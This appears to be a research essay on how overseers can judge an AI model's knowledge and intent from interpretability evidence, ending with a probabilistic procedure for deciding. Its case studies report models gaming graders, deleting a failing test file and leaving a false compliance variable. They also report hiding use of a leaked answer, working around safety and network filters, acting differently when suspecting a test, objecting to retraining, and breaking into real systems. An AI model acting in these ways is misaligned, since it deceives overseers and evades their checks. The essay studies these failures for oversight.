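Training the models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the results of experiments, but they misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

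The researchers also checked whether a trained model was drawing on information about itself that an outsider lacks. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen's behavior, then did the same with data about Llama's. If the models had such information, each should have predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Instead, a model's answers about what would change its behavior were about as accurate as those of the other model trained on the same data. The researchers note that an earlier study with the same two models did find such an advantage on hint tests, so the question isn't settled.

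## Representing a wrong, knowing it and intending it

When a model has done something harmful, overseers often examine its activations to find out whether it meant to. If a feature labeled "concealment" was active during the act, they tend to infer that the model represented concealment, therefore knew it was concealing something, and therefore meant to.

Representing a wrong, knowing it and intending it require progressively more of a model. A model represents concealment if some internal state carries information about it, as happens when the model reads a detective story. To know that it is concealing something, the model must also take itself to be doing so at that moment. To intend it, the model must act in order to conceal. A model that deletes a log only to free disk space may know that it is destroying evidence without intending to conceal anything.

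The doubts also add up. Suppose an overseer is 90% sure that the model represented concealment. If it did, the overseer thinks it 70% likely that it knew, and if it knew, 70% likely that it meant to. The probability that the model meant to conceal something is then

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.44,

so intent is less likely than not, although each step looked likely.

According to the standard philosophical definitions that Williams and colleagues cite, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to believe something false, and lying means asserting something one doesn't believe. A mistake, a joke or a line in a role play can be false without being a lie, and a true statement can deceive. Philosophers disagree about whether even the best models have the beliefs and intentions that these definitions require. We could drop that requirement and call any system deceptive if it reliably misleads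 people, but then its activations would have no bearing on whether it is deceptive.

Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for the thing in the world that it represents. This makes it easy to confuse the two. A "concealment feature" represents concealment but doesn't have to be an instance of it, just as a representation of red doesn't have to be red.

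In one simulated conversation, for example, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a small group of partners in June 2026, calmly refused to consent to a kind of retraining and said it would not resort to sabotage. An activation verbalizer, which can invent details, described the same tokens as "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warned against reading this as the model's real attitude, because the whole conversation was about its autonomy and its objection to retraining. The model also could hardly have promised not to commit sabotage without representing sabotage.

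Even intentional concealment can be justified. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that hides dangerous abilities from regulators and another that withholds the home addresses of public figures. Both hold back information the model has, but a developer should want to remove only the first.

### Standards for calling a state a belief

To say that a model knows something it represents, we need a standard for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose one in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They note that the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on language models. For example, a person who would rather get a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely, but a model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Since researchers can read and change a model's internal states, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking there for a state that marks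 sentences as true or false and helps determine the output.

They set four requirements, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The last column of the table shows how they apply to a state that supposedly means "I am breaking a rule".

| Requirement | What the state must do | How the "breaking a rule" state could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right where the model should know the answer | It is just as active when the model keeps the rule |
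| Coherence | Be logically consistent and survive rewording | It is active for both "this breaks the rule" and "this doesn't break the rule" |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way across subjects | It tracks broken rules in coding but not in accounting |
| Use | Guide what the model does | Changing it makes no difference to the model's behavior |

No single requirement is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model believed a sentence. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the pair added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences.

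Researchers can test whether a state is coherent without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer won't think it is both. However, a state that tracked what most Westerners believe would be fairly coherent too, so passing this test doesn't show that a state represents what the model itself takes to be true.

Researchers have barely tested the features in incident reports against these requirements. They know which texts activate a "policy violation" feature, but this links the feature only to a concept, and an overseer wants to know whether the model believes a whole statement, that this action violates this policy. There is better evidence that the model uses the "unsafe and risky code" feature from the credential search, because strengthening it often made the model stop and call the task unsafe, as we would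 expect if the model had come to believe the task was unsafe.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) use a looser standard in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They count a representation as a belief if it arises in response to the input and guides the model as it answers, whether or not the model holds it to be true. In one task, they told models that the capital of France was New York and then asked for the capital. While a model reasoned, they measured how easily they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from its activations. Strengthening one of the two competing beliefs steered the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

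This is good evidence of use, but it doesn't distinguish believing a claim from following an instruction. The score for Google's Gemma-3 27B was positive when Paris dominated and negative when New York did. The median was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false claim. It fell to −0.40 when the prompt attributed the claim to an encyclopedia, and to −0.49 when the prompt told the model to treat the user's word as authoritative. That instruction gives the model no reason to think that New York is the capital, yet by this measure it produced the strongest belief that it is. An overseer who wants to know whether a model knew it was breaking a rule needs something closer to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard.

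### A sum that didn't match the tool

Anthropic's investigators have looked inside several models for signs of knowledge and intent. In one case, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 when the correct sum was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's answer. Its instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's output and that the model should report results accurately. An overseer reading the transcript could reasonably suspect that the model was hiding something.

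The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception and to something being incorrect only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at the tokens just before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports this conclusion, because the answer the model had worked out before using the tool outweighed the tool's result.

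The graph explains well why the model answered 491, but not why it didn't mention the tool's result of 492, which is the part that looked like concealment. The model may have dismissed that result as an error, or it may have taken advantage of the fact that the user couldn't see it. To find out, researchers could tell the model that the user can see the tool's output. If the model then began to mention the mismatch, its silence would have depended on what the user could check.

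### A workaround for a blocked permission

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview tried to write a dangerous permission setting into a script, and a safety filter blocked it. The model acknowledged that the filter was right, then immediately planned a workaround. As it wrote the plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, though the text mentioned none of these. Someone who saw only the features would naturally conclude that the model knew it was doing wrong.

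The verbalizer's descriptions, however, presented the workaround as something the task legitimately required. Anthropic reconciled the two by saying that the features tracked the model getting around a check, rather than a judgment that this was wrong. Similarly, drivers who take a back road to avoid a toll know they are avoiding it but may see nothing wrong with that.

This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The descriptions came from the moment the filter first blocked the model, while the secrecy features were active later, as it wrote the plan, so the model's view could have changed in between. The verbalizer may also have invented the legitimacy, or picked up an excuse the model was making to itself. And a model that agrees that blocking a setting was right has some reason to doubt that a workaround is allowed.

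The filter caught the workaround too, and this time the model gave up and wrote a clean script. That is weak evidence against the model being determined to evade the filter. A stronger test would add an instruction that workarounds for blocked settings need the user's approval. A model that had thought the workaround was legitimate should usually ask for approval. One that already knew the user would object has learned much less from the instruction, so its behavior should change less. The result would help to show whether the first attempt was a mistake or misalignment.

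### A leaked answer and a widened interval

The evidence of intent is much better in another case from an early version of Mythos Preview. The model had to estimate a number, and its instructions forbade it to read certain database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from. It also reported a wider confidence interval than it needed, reasoning in its visible text that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

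No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, so Anthropic judged that part to be an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as the model chose the interval, and the verbalizer produced text about needing to avoid looking as if it knew the true value.

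Here the model wrote down how the interval should look, so the overseer doesn't have to infer an intention from a label. Someone who already knows the exact figure has no honest reason to widen the interval. The model's actions also fit the definition of deception, even though the estimate was correct and within the interval, because together they would lead a reader to believe the model had worked out the answer.

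The internal evidence agrees with the visible reasoning but isn't fully independent of it. The model had just written about how plausible the interval would look, so its activations would probably have contained something about suspicion whatever its motive. The features are better evidence that the model didn't plan the leak, though a missing feature is weak evidence because the researchers' set of features is incomplete.

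One of Anthropic's readings is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. When the model reasoned that it had acted unintentionally, a feature for rationalizing theft was active, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model considered its own explanation a somewhat dishonest excuse. But if the search was an accident, the explanation was true of the search and would be an excuse only for what the model did next. The feature may have been responding to that excuse, or just to a passage in which someone explains away having taken something.

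Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version of Mythos Preview.

### A false statement for a grader

During training, Mythos Preview received a task with an instruction not to use macros or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its program it defined an unused variable indicating that it had used none. The model never mentioned a grader in its text, but the verbalizer described the variable as a signal to whoever might check the work and as a trick to hide what the program did.

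The variable is itself evidence of a motive, since a false statement that does nothing in a program is useful only if someone reads it. But the model could have innocently written the line as a reminder of the rule, then broken the rule further down. The verbalizer's descriptions count against this explanation, though Anthropic didn't test whether the model's thoughts about a grader affected what it wrote.

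In a similar case, the model deleted a test file that its changes had caused to fail, despite instructions not to modify test files. It argued that removing a file is different from modifying one, and it left the deletion out of its final report. The verbalizer's output referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens. Labeled features showed no sign of a grader, and Anthropic suspects that its set of features was too small to reveal one. However, the prompt had described how the model would earn its reward, so the model was bound to represent grading in some way, and finding such a representation is little evidence of why it deleted the file.

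Anthropic later ran the missing experiment on a version of Mythos 5. It first separated cases where the model merely registered that a grader existed from cases where it seemed to consider how to please one. Then, in coding tasks where a grader would be easy to exploit, the researchers suppressed directions related to grading. The model became less likely to declare that it was following instructions, to advertise its own good conduct and to flag minor decisions as judgment calls. Its rewards for behavior also fell. So a representation of a grader can cause a model to make reassuring statements about compliance, and the false variable looks like an extreme example of such a statement.

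This makes the less innocent explanation of the variable more likely, but the experiment used a different model and measured habits of presentation, not false statements. Anthropic also found that the training prompts influenced those habits. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real use made the habits rarer, even though the verbalizer's output showed only modestly fewer signs of grader awareness.

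### Suspecting a test

Overseers have the same difficulty with evaluation awareness, which is when a model represents that it is being tested. A model may behave well because it cares about the outcome or because it suspects someone is watching, and its behavior looks the same either way. In one test, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. Its reasoning was about nuclear proliferation and didn't mention a test, but the verbalizer's output described a safety evaluation.

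Anthropic measured how common evaluation awareness was in automated audits, in which another model invents scenarios and plays the user. It first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing. In 83.0% of the remaining turns, it found no sign of awareness, spoken or unspoken. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unspoken. It also examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company and found unspoken awareness in seven (roughly 0.3%). Those sessions involved lower stakes than many of the audits, so part of the difference may come from the subject matter.

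Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three manipulations on Opus 4.6 to check that a verbalizer can detect evaluation awareness. They compared tests with real use and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic; the previous section describes those results. They also steered the model towards or away from a representation of being in a test. On all six evaluations they tried, the verbalizer reported more awareness when they steered towards the representation and less when they steered away from it, including on evaluations where the model never mentioned testing.

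Anthropic's audits covered a different model, Mythos Preview, and sampled only the point just before each reply, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled tokens from throughout the responses. They treat the measure as relative, so the 7.6% figure is best used to compare sets of conversations.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the verbalizer with probes and with a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three gave higher scores for more suspicious scenarios but agreed only weakly with one another. They disagreed most on scenarios built from real coding sessions, which the probes could barely tell from ordinary use, though the other two measures still could. Anthropic suggests the measures may capture different aspects of awareness, or some may be noisy or biased. The follow-up question may also lead a model to work out for the first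 time that it was in a test. Herrmann and Levinstein think a measurement of belief should give the same answer when researchers take it in slightly different ways, and by that standard nobody has yet isolated a single belief that "this is a test".

Suppressing the representation in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misaligned behavior, mainly by making the model more willing to help people misuse it. It had only small effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with the representation suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally did. So its suspicions explained some of its good behavior in tests, but apparently not most of it.

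The result for Mythos 5 is less clear. Anthropic suppressed three directions related to evaluation awareness, but only one both reduced open talk of testing and clearly increased misaligned behavior. Anthropic also suppressed unrelated directions, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, and some of these increased misaligned behavior by a comparable amount. Part of the increase may therefore come simply from disturbing the network.

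Where steering had the largest effects, the model often identified the problem in its chain of thought and then went ahead anyway, or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them. If so, a model can know that something is wrong in both a test and real use, but refuse only in the test.

### When one circuit acts and another disapproves

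A model that notices a problem and goes ahead anyway seems to have two attitudes to the same act. In the credential search, features for security risks were active alongside features for persisting after failure, trying a fallback method and finding a reward. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. This assumes that something in the network compared the two. Instead, one circuit may have pushed towards the search and another against it, and the stronger one determined the outcome without any comparison.

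If the model weighs risk against benefit, telling it plainly that the risk is larger should make the search less likely. If its decision instead depends on which concept is more strongly active, vivid wording might matter more than the size of the risk. An experimenter could vary the wording and the stated risk separately and measure which has the greater effect.

People also act against their own judgment. When a man on a diet eats a cake while thinking that he shouldn't, we attribute both the eating and the disapproval to him, partly because the disapproval can affect his conduct. It might have stopped him, and it may lead him to avoid the bakery tomorrow. We can ask whether a network's features affect its behavior in the same way. The "unsafe and risky code" feature could stop the credential search when it was strong enough, so it makes sense to say that the model disapproved to some degree.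 If a feature for disapproval never changed the model's behavior, it would be better to describe it as information about how people regard such acts.

On this view, the reason for the act is whatever drove it, and the model's disapproval is a separate fact that an overseer should also report. "It searched for the credentials to finish the task, despite registering the risk" is more accurate than either "it wanted to finish the task" or "it knew this was wrong".

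The second fact matters for training. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to delete some files but lacked the deletion tool because of a bug. It emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active. The solution was valid and harmless, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral.

### The assistant character and the network

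So far we have treated the model as having one set of attitudes. But a language model can write the words of many characters, and companies train it to write mainly as one, the assistant. When an overseer asks the model for its reasons, the assistant character answers. The network that produces this character also represents the user, the people in the conversation and whatever is likely to come next.

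An attitude that researchers find in a model's activations may belong to someone other than the assistant. Anthropic notes that its emotion probes detect emotion concepts for any character in the text, including the user and fictional people. If a direction for guilt is active while the assistant deletes a file, researchers still have to show that the guilt is the assistant's.

A furious writer once sent Mythos 5 abuse about its drafting mistakes. In its visible reasoning, the model accepted the criticisms as fair. The verbalizer described the writer as manipulative and abusive, words that appeared nowhere in the conversation. The assistant may have been hiding its opinion, or the network may have represented the scene as most readers would while the assistant held the charitable view it expressed. Anthropic leans toward the first reading, but the description fits both.

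Sometimes the network produces an output that the assistant character is clearly trying to avoid. In a failure that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer to a problem was 24 and then wrote 48. It noticed the mistake and seemed increasingly frustrated, but kept writing 48. Anthropic hypothesized that the model had memorized mathematics problems with wrong answers. If so, the 48 came from memorization and not from any of the assistant's reasons. The assistant was trying to write 24, so it would be wrong to conclude that it intended to give a false answer, even though the network produced one and the model had represented it as false.

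Another example is a version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained without the usual refusals so that it could test dangerous abilities. This version often said that an AI system shouldn't help with dangerous requests, and then helped. Training had changed what the model did more than what the assistant said about it. An overseer who predicted its behavior from its stated disapproval would have been wrong most of the time.

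The character sometimes does influence the decision. In Petrova and Burden's study of models that recommended harmful products, the persona that the prompt set up drove most of the decision, so its values were part of the explanation. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether the assistant's reasons caused the act. If they didn't, the overseer has learned something about the character but still needs an explanation of the act.

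### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos 5

In the summary of its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It added that its analyses of the model's internal states indicate that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. The literal claim covers reckless actions in general.

The claim is narrower later in the same document, which leaves the strongest wording in the part that most people will read. The list of main findings limits the awareness to "some cases". The technical section adds that the verbalizer can hallucinate, and that its descriptions alone show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. Two months earlier, Anthropic was more careful about Mythos Preview, writing that features active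 during such actions often indicated some degree of awareness.

The published cases support the narrower claim. In one audit, the model's instructions prohibited direct internet access, and a filter had just blocked its first attempt. In its visible reasoning, the model described its next step as a check on whether the network was reachable, but it worded the command to get past the filter. The verbalizer described a deliberate bypass. The model almost certainly knew it was circumventing a restriction, and an overseer could have concluded this from the transcript, because the form of the command served no other purpose.

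The verbalizer matters more in a case of fabrication, where a user asked about an image that had failed to load and the model described it in detail. Models can do this by mistake, but the verbalizer repeatedly described the answer as made up, which is some evidence that the model knew it was. Nobody tested whether suppressing that representation would have changed the answer.

These examples can't show how often the model is aware of breaking a rule. Anthropic's automated investigator worked mostly on transcripts that probes or other checks had already flagged as concerning. It was also told to look for differences between the model's internal states and its stated reasoning, so it was likely to find some.

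Researchers could test the general claim by taking a random sample of reckless actions and comparing each with the same action in a setting where the user had allowed it. Deleting a file, for example, takes much the same commands with or without permission. If the supposed awareness of transgression were equally strong in both cases, it would be a response to deletion rather than to breaking a rule. If it were strong only when the user hadn't given permission, the claim would have good support.

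Even then, awareness would not be the same as intending harm. A driver who speeds through a village to catch a train knows the danger but doesn't want to hit anyone. We call that reckless, and Anthropic uses the same word for Mythos 5. In the cases Anthropic describes, the model was usually trying to finish a task a user had given it.

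## Which account an overseer should act on

Overseers usually have to respond to an incident before anyone knows what the model knew or intended. Anthropic was in this position in the summer of 2026, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, notes that it later walked this letter back (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the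 matter better.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then it had changed some practices, although its investigation was unfinished. Anthropic could start making repairs without knowing the models' motives, but it needed to know them before telling Congress that the models' goals weren't at fault.

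### Five rules for choosing between accounts

An overseer with two conflicting accounts of a decision could follow any of these rules:

1. Internal evidence overrides the model's statements.
2. The model's stated reasoning stands until someone shows that it is unfaithful.
3. A counterfactual test decides.
4. Believe an account only when independent methods agree on it.
5. Act on the more worrying account until the evidence excludes it.

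The best argument for letting internal evidence override a model's statements is that a model can probably shape its words more easily than its activations. Training often rewards text for looking good, and Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried a 1 when doing addition, although its network did not. In a post about its research priorities, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also calls tools that examine a model's internals "decorrelated", meaning their weak points differ from those of other safety methods.

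But feature labels and verbalizers can be wrong, so following this rule often means trusting one unreliable description over another. When Claude Opus 4.6 left out a rigged tool's answer, an overseer who relied only on the word "deception" in the verbalizer's output would have accused the model of a plan that the researchers found no sign of. Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers the field "weak at being complete or precise". A narrower rule is easier to defend. If researchers change something inside the network and the decision changes, that result should outweigh a statement implying that it wouldn't.

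Accepting a model's stated reasoning is practical. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, it searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan had flagged. No company could trace circuits for even a small fraction of those. An overseer therefore has to accept the stated reasoning in most transcripts. Google DeepMind's team finds monitoring the chain of thought "surprisingly helpful", especially on the most complex tasks.

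The objection is that this rule puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the stated reasoning, the side least able to meet it. Showing that reasoning is unfaithful takes expensive experiments, and people mostly run them when they are already suspicious. When a model's reasoning leaves out the real cause of its decision, they often have no reason to suspect it. Anthropic's early statements about the break-ins, for example, relied too heavily on what the models had written. Stated reasoning is a sensible default for choosing which transcripts to examine closely, but a poor default for judging the transcripts chosen.

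Counterfactual tests are the best way to settle a dispute between two accounts, because the accounts contradict each other only if they predict different results for some change. The summer's events included something close to such a test. If the misconfiguration fully explained the break-ins, models should have behaved much better when given internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 this access in its own security testing, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The two sets of tests differed in other ways too, so the comparison is loose, but it counts against blaming the configuration alone.

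A designed experiment would be better, though it can still mislead if the edit misses its target or a second motive replaces the first. Models that reason at length are harder to test because, as Google DeepMind's team points out, rerunning one often produces a completely different line of reasoning, and editing its thoughts may break something. Some accounts also differ only in situations that nobody can stage convincingly. For example, a model that misbehaves only when it is sure no one is watching will pass every test it recognizes.

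Requiring agreement among independent methods protects against the flaws of any one of them. *Model Incrimination* takes this approach. Google DeepMind's team also wants rigorous evidence before anyone raises an alarm, because serious action will need justifying to people outside the team. It concedes that a model that schemes while evading detection may leave "no smoking gun", and the rule is weakest against such a model. If three independent methods each flag 60% of the bad cases and 15% of the benign ones, acting only when all three agree would cut false alarms to 0.3% of benign cases but catch only 22% of the bad ones. The rule also gives no guidance when the methods disagree, which is when an overseer most needs it.

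Acting on the more worrying account makes sense when missing a case of bad intent would do far more harm than a false alarm. Many precautions are also easy to reverse. But evidence can almost never rule out the worrying account, because a sufficiently cautious schemer could produce any pattern of good behavior. An overseer who always acted on that account would therefore never stop treating the model as a suspect. This approach can also lead to the wrong fix. If a model deleted files because its instructions were ambiguous, retraining it against deception leaves the ambiguous instructions in place for the next model. Google DeepMind's team takes the more moderate position that developers should apply mitigations even when the cause was benign, but shouldn't "freak out over nothing".

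The last rule is about what to do, unlike the others, which are about what to believe. An overseer can think the benign account is probably right and still take precautions in case it isn't. Anthropic could have sealed its test environments in July and told Congress it didn't yet know why the models had acted as they did.

### What the overseer needs the account for

An account can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) distinguishes between claims to predict a decision, to give a rationale for it and to explain it, which people tend to conflate. Wang writes about language models that offer accounts of human decisions, but the distinction also applies to accounts of a model's own decisions.

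Accuracy on new invoices is evidence that someone can predict the invoice-checking model's decisions. A rationale only has to be coherent and plausible, so readers' judgment is enough to support it. An explanation has to identify what produced the decision. Accurate predictions and a plausible rationale together don't establish that, because a system could guess each decision from surface patterns and then attach a convincing rationale.

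Wang therefore sets four conditions for claiming an explanation. The investigator must specify what the account is supposed to get right, such as the information used or the rule followed. The evidence must distinguish the account from weaker rivals that merely make good stories. The test must suit the target, and the conclusion must extend no further than the cases tested. For example, a language model might explain why people turn down a gamble by citing loss aversion, a stronger reaction to losses than to equal gains. But a general dislike of risk would predict many of the same refusals. An experimenter could tell the two apart by changing the reference point so that people see the same outcomes as gains. This should affect their choices much more if loss aversion is the cause.

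An overseer can easily produce a rival account that is only storytelling by removing the model's reasoning from a transcript, showing another model the situation and the decision, and asking it for reasons. If these reasons are as plausible as the original reasoning and predict the results of experiments equally well, the original's plausibility is no evidence that it reflects what caused the decision. Wang suggests a similar comparison for accounts of human choices.

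Wang thinks the most serious opposing view is that accurate prediction plus a plausible rationale already deserves to be called an explanation. Knowing the cause hardly matters for some purposes, such as when a company only wants to know how many invoices need human review. But the cause becomes important when someone plans to change something based on the account, because a pattern that held before the change may not hold after it.

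To repair a fault, the overseer needs to know which factor to change, so counterfactual tests should carry the most weight. Often the best test is to try the repair. If the company believes that a familiar supplier name outweighs signs of forgery, it can hide the name from the model and see whether forged invoices still get through. Evidence from the model's internals helps most when the repair will also change those internals, as further training does. The model's stated reason is useful mainly for suggesting what to try.

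To decide whether to release a model, an overseer mostly needs to predict how often it will cause harm in use, how bad the harm will be and whether safeguards will stop it. The overseer can predict much of this from a good record in realistic tests, without any account of the model's motives. Motives become important when the record is no longer a reliable guide, for instance if the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Mistakes are also most harmful in these situations, which is a further reason to take precautions in case the more worrying account is true.

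Judging whether a model is trustworthy is harder, because trusting it means relying on it in situations where nobody will check. That judgment needs an explanation that covers many kinds of situation, which a single experiment can't supply, so it is worth waiting for several methods to agree. Google DeepMind's team considers it easier to incriminate a model over one specific act than to prove a model aligned, so a mechanistic finding can more easily destroy trust than establish it.

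Someone affected by a decision needs a different kind of explanation. Suppose the model rejects a supplier's invoice and the supplier asks why. An attribution graph wouldn't help. On what Wang calls the pragmatic view, a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps the person understand the decision, contest it or act on it. Such a rationale needs little detail, but it still has to be true. If the supplier is told that the amount was wrong, corrects it and is rejected again because the model doesn't recognize the name, the rationale has failed even by this standard. The company should give the supplier only the reasons it has checked by changing the invoice and running the model again.

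### A worked case with invented figures

The following case, in which every number is invented, shows how an overseer could combine conflicting evidence. A company uses a model to maintain its servers, and the model deletes a log that recorded a mistake it had made an hour earlier. The disk is nearly full, and the model mentions only the need for space in its chain of thought, but a feature labeled "concealment" is active when it deletes the log.

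From past incidents, the company estimates that 2 in 100 such deletions involve bad intent, meaning here that the model acts to hide its mistake. The odds of bad intent before looking at this case are therefore 2 to 98. The table gives the probability of each piece of evidence under the two accounts. The likelihood ratio is the probability under bad intent divided by the probability under the other account, so a ratio above 1 favors bad intent.

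| Evidence | If intent was bad | If intent was benign | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concealment feature is active | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| The reasoning looks innocent | 70% | 95% | 0.74 |

If the two pieces of evidence are independent under each account, the overseer can multiply the prior odds by both ratios:

(2/98) × (0.60/0.15) × (0.70/0.95) ≈ 0.060.

Odds of 0.060 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.060/1.060, or about 5.7%. Of 10,000 such deletions, 200 would involve bad intent, and 84 of those would show both an active feature and innocent reasoning. About 1,397 of the 9,800 benign deletions would also show both. The probability is low because benign deletions are 49 times as common as bad ones, which outweighs the feature being four times as common in bad cases.

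In cases like this one, an overseer who let the feature override the reasoning would conclude that the model was hiding its mistake, and would be wrong about 94% of the time. Accepting the reasoning instead would avoid those errors but miss all 84 bad cases.

The company now reruns the model with the same log and plenty of free disk space, and the model deletes the log anyway. Suppose this would happen in 80% of cases with bad intent and 10% of benign cases, where the model might delete old logs out of habit. The deletion is then eight times as likely under bad intent, which raises the odds of bad intent to about 0.48 and the probability to 32%. If the model had left the log alone, the probability would have fallen to 1.3%.

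### How likely is likely enough

A probability of 32% still means that the benign account is about twice as likely as the other. Whether to act depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the probability of bad intent, C the cost of a false alarm and K the cost of missing a bad case. If correct decisions cost nothing extra, acting is better on average when

pK > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + K).

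If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/21, or 4.8%. The company should therefore act even at 5.7%, before it runs the experiment, though only by a small margin. Counting a false alarm as one unit of loss, the expected loss is 0.94 units from acting and 1.13 from doing nothing.

Running the experiment first is much better than either. If the company acts only when the model deletes the log again, it will raise a false alarm in about 9% of cases and miss bad intent in about 1%, for an average loss of 0.32 units. So the experiment is worth running if the loss from running it is less than about 0.6 of the loss from a false alarm and the company can safely wait for the result.

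Each response needs its own threshold, because a false alarm does more harm with some responses than with others. Asking a person to approve deletions is a minor nuisance, so a miss might be 200 times as harmful as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.5%. The company should start requiring approval as soon as it notices the problem. Withdrawing the model from every server is far more disruptive. If a miss is only twice as harmful as withdrawing the model unnecessarily, the threshold is 33%, and even the result of the experiment falls slightly short of it.

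### When the evidence overlaps

The calculation assumed that each piece of evidence was independent of the others once the overseer knew whether the intent was bad, but real evidence about a model often isn't independent in this way. Suppose the company also runs an activation verbalizer, and it describes the model as hiding something. On its own, the verbalizer gives such descriptions in 60% of bad cases and 15% of benign ones, the same rates at which the feature is active. But both tools read the same activations, so whatever caused a false alarm in one may have caused one in the other. The table shows how much the verbalizer's description adds to the 5.7% from before the experiment, depending on how often the verbalizer agrees with the feature when the feature is active.

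| How the verbalizer relates to the feature | Agreement in bad cases | Agreement in benign cases | Probability of bad intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 15% | 19% |
| Overlaps heavily | 90% | 75% | 6.7% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 5.7% |

An overseer who treated the tools as independent when they overlapped heavily would more than triple their estimate of the probability of bad intent, when the evidence should barely change it. Experiments can be double-counted in the same way. If the company ran a slightly reworded version of its test and counted the result as another independent factor of eight, the estimate would rise from 32% to 79%. But if the model classified the first version as artificial, it probably classified the second that way too.

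The feature and the reasoning may also be related, which can raise or lower the probability. A model that strongly represents concealment may also be careful about what it writes. If its reasoning looks innocent in 95% of the bad cases in which the feature is active, innocent-looking reasoning no longer distinguishes those cases from benign ones, and the probability is 7.5%. Or such a model may tend to reveal something in its reasoning. If the reasoning looks innocent in only 55% of those cases, the probability is 4.5%. Both assumptions are compatible with the overall rate of 70%, but only the second puts the case below the 4.8% threshold.

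The prior matters at least as much. With a prior of 1% instead of 2%, the same evidence gives a posterior of 2.9%. Nobody has reliable figures like these for real incidents, because measuring them would require many cases where the model's true intent was known. Researchers could estimate them from models deliberately trained to misbehave, but the estimates may not apply to models that learned to misbehave by accident. A result of 5.7% is therefore close enough to the threshold that it is best treated as a reason to run the experiment. The calculation is more useful for identifying which assumptions the decision depends on than for its exact percentage.

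### A procedure for the overseer

In the case of the deleted log, an overseer should first take temporary precautions, such as requiring approval for deletions, and keep them in place during the investigation.

1. State both accounts as claims about the same decision. "The model deleted the log to free disk space" is one. "A concealment feature was active" is not yet its rival, because it doesn't say what the feature did. "A representation of hiding the mistake made the deletion more likely" is.

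2. Find a case in which the two accounts predict different results. If the model only wanted space, a half-empty disk should make the deletion rare, and it shouldn't matter whether the log records a mistake. If it was hiding the mistake, the disk should matter less, and a log with no mistake in it should usually survive. If no such case exists, both accounts may be true.

3. Write the predictions down and run the case many times, alongside the original version. Twenty runs of each would be enough to reveal a drop in deletions from 80% to 10%, but not a drop from 80% to 70%. Change the disk and the log separately and then together, in case one motive takes over when the other is gone.

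4. Intervene inside the network. Weaken and strengthen the concealment feature, and make changes of the same size in unrelated directions for comparison. The worrying account gains a lot of support if weakening the feature prevents deletions only when the log records a mistake. If the deletions continue, the network may have found another route to the same action, so this is weaker evidence for the benign account.

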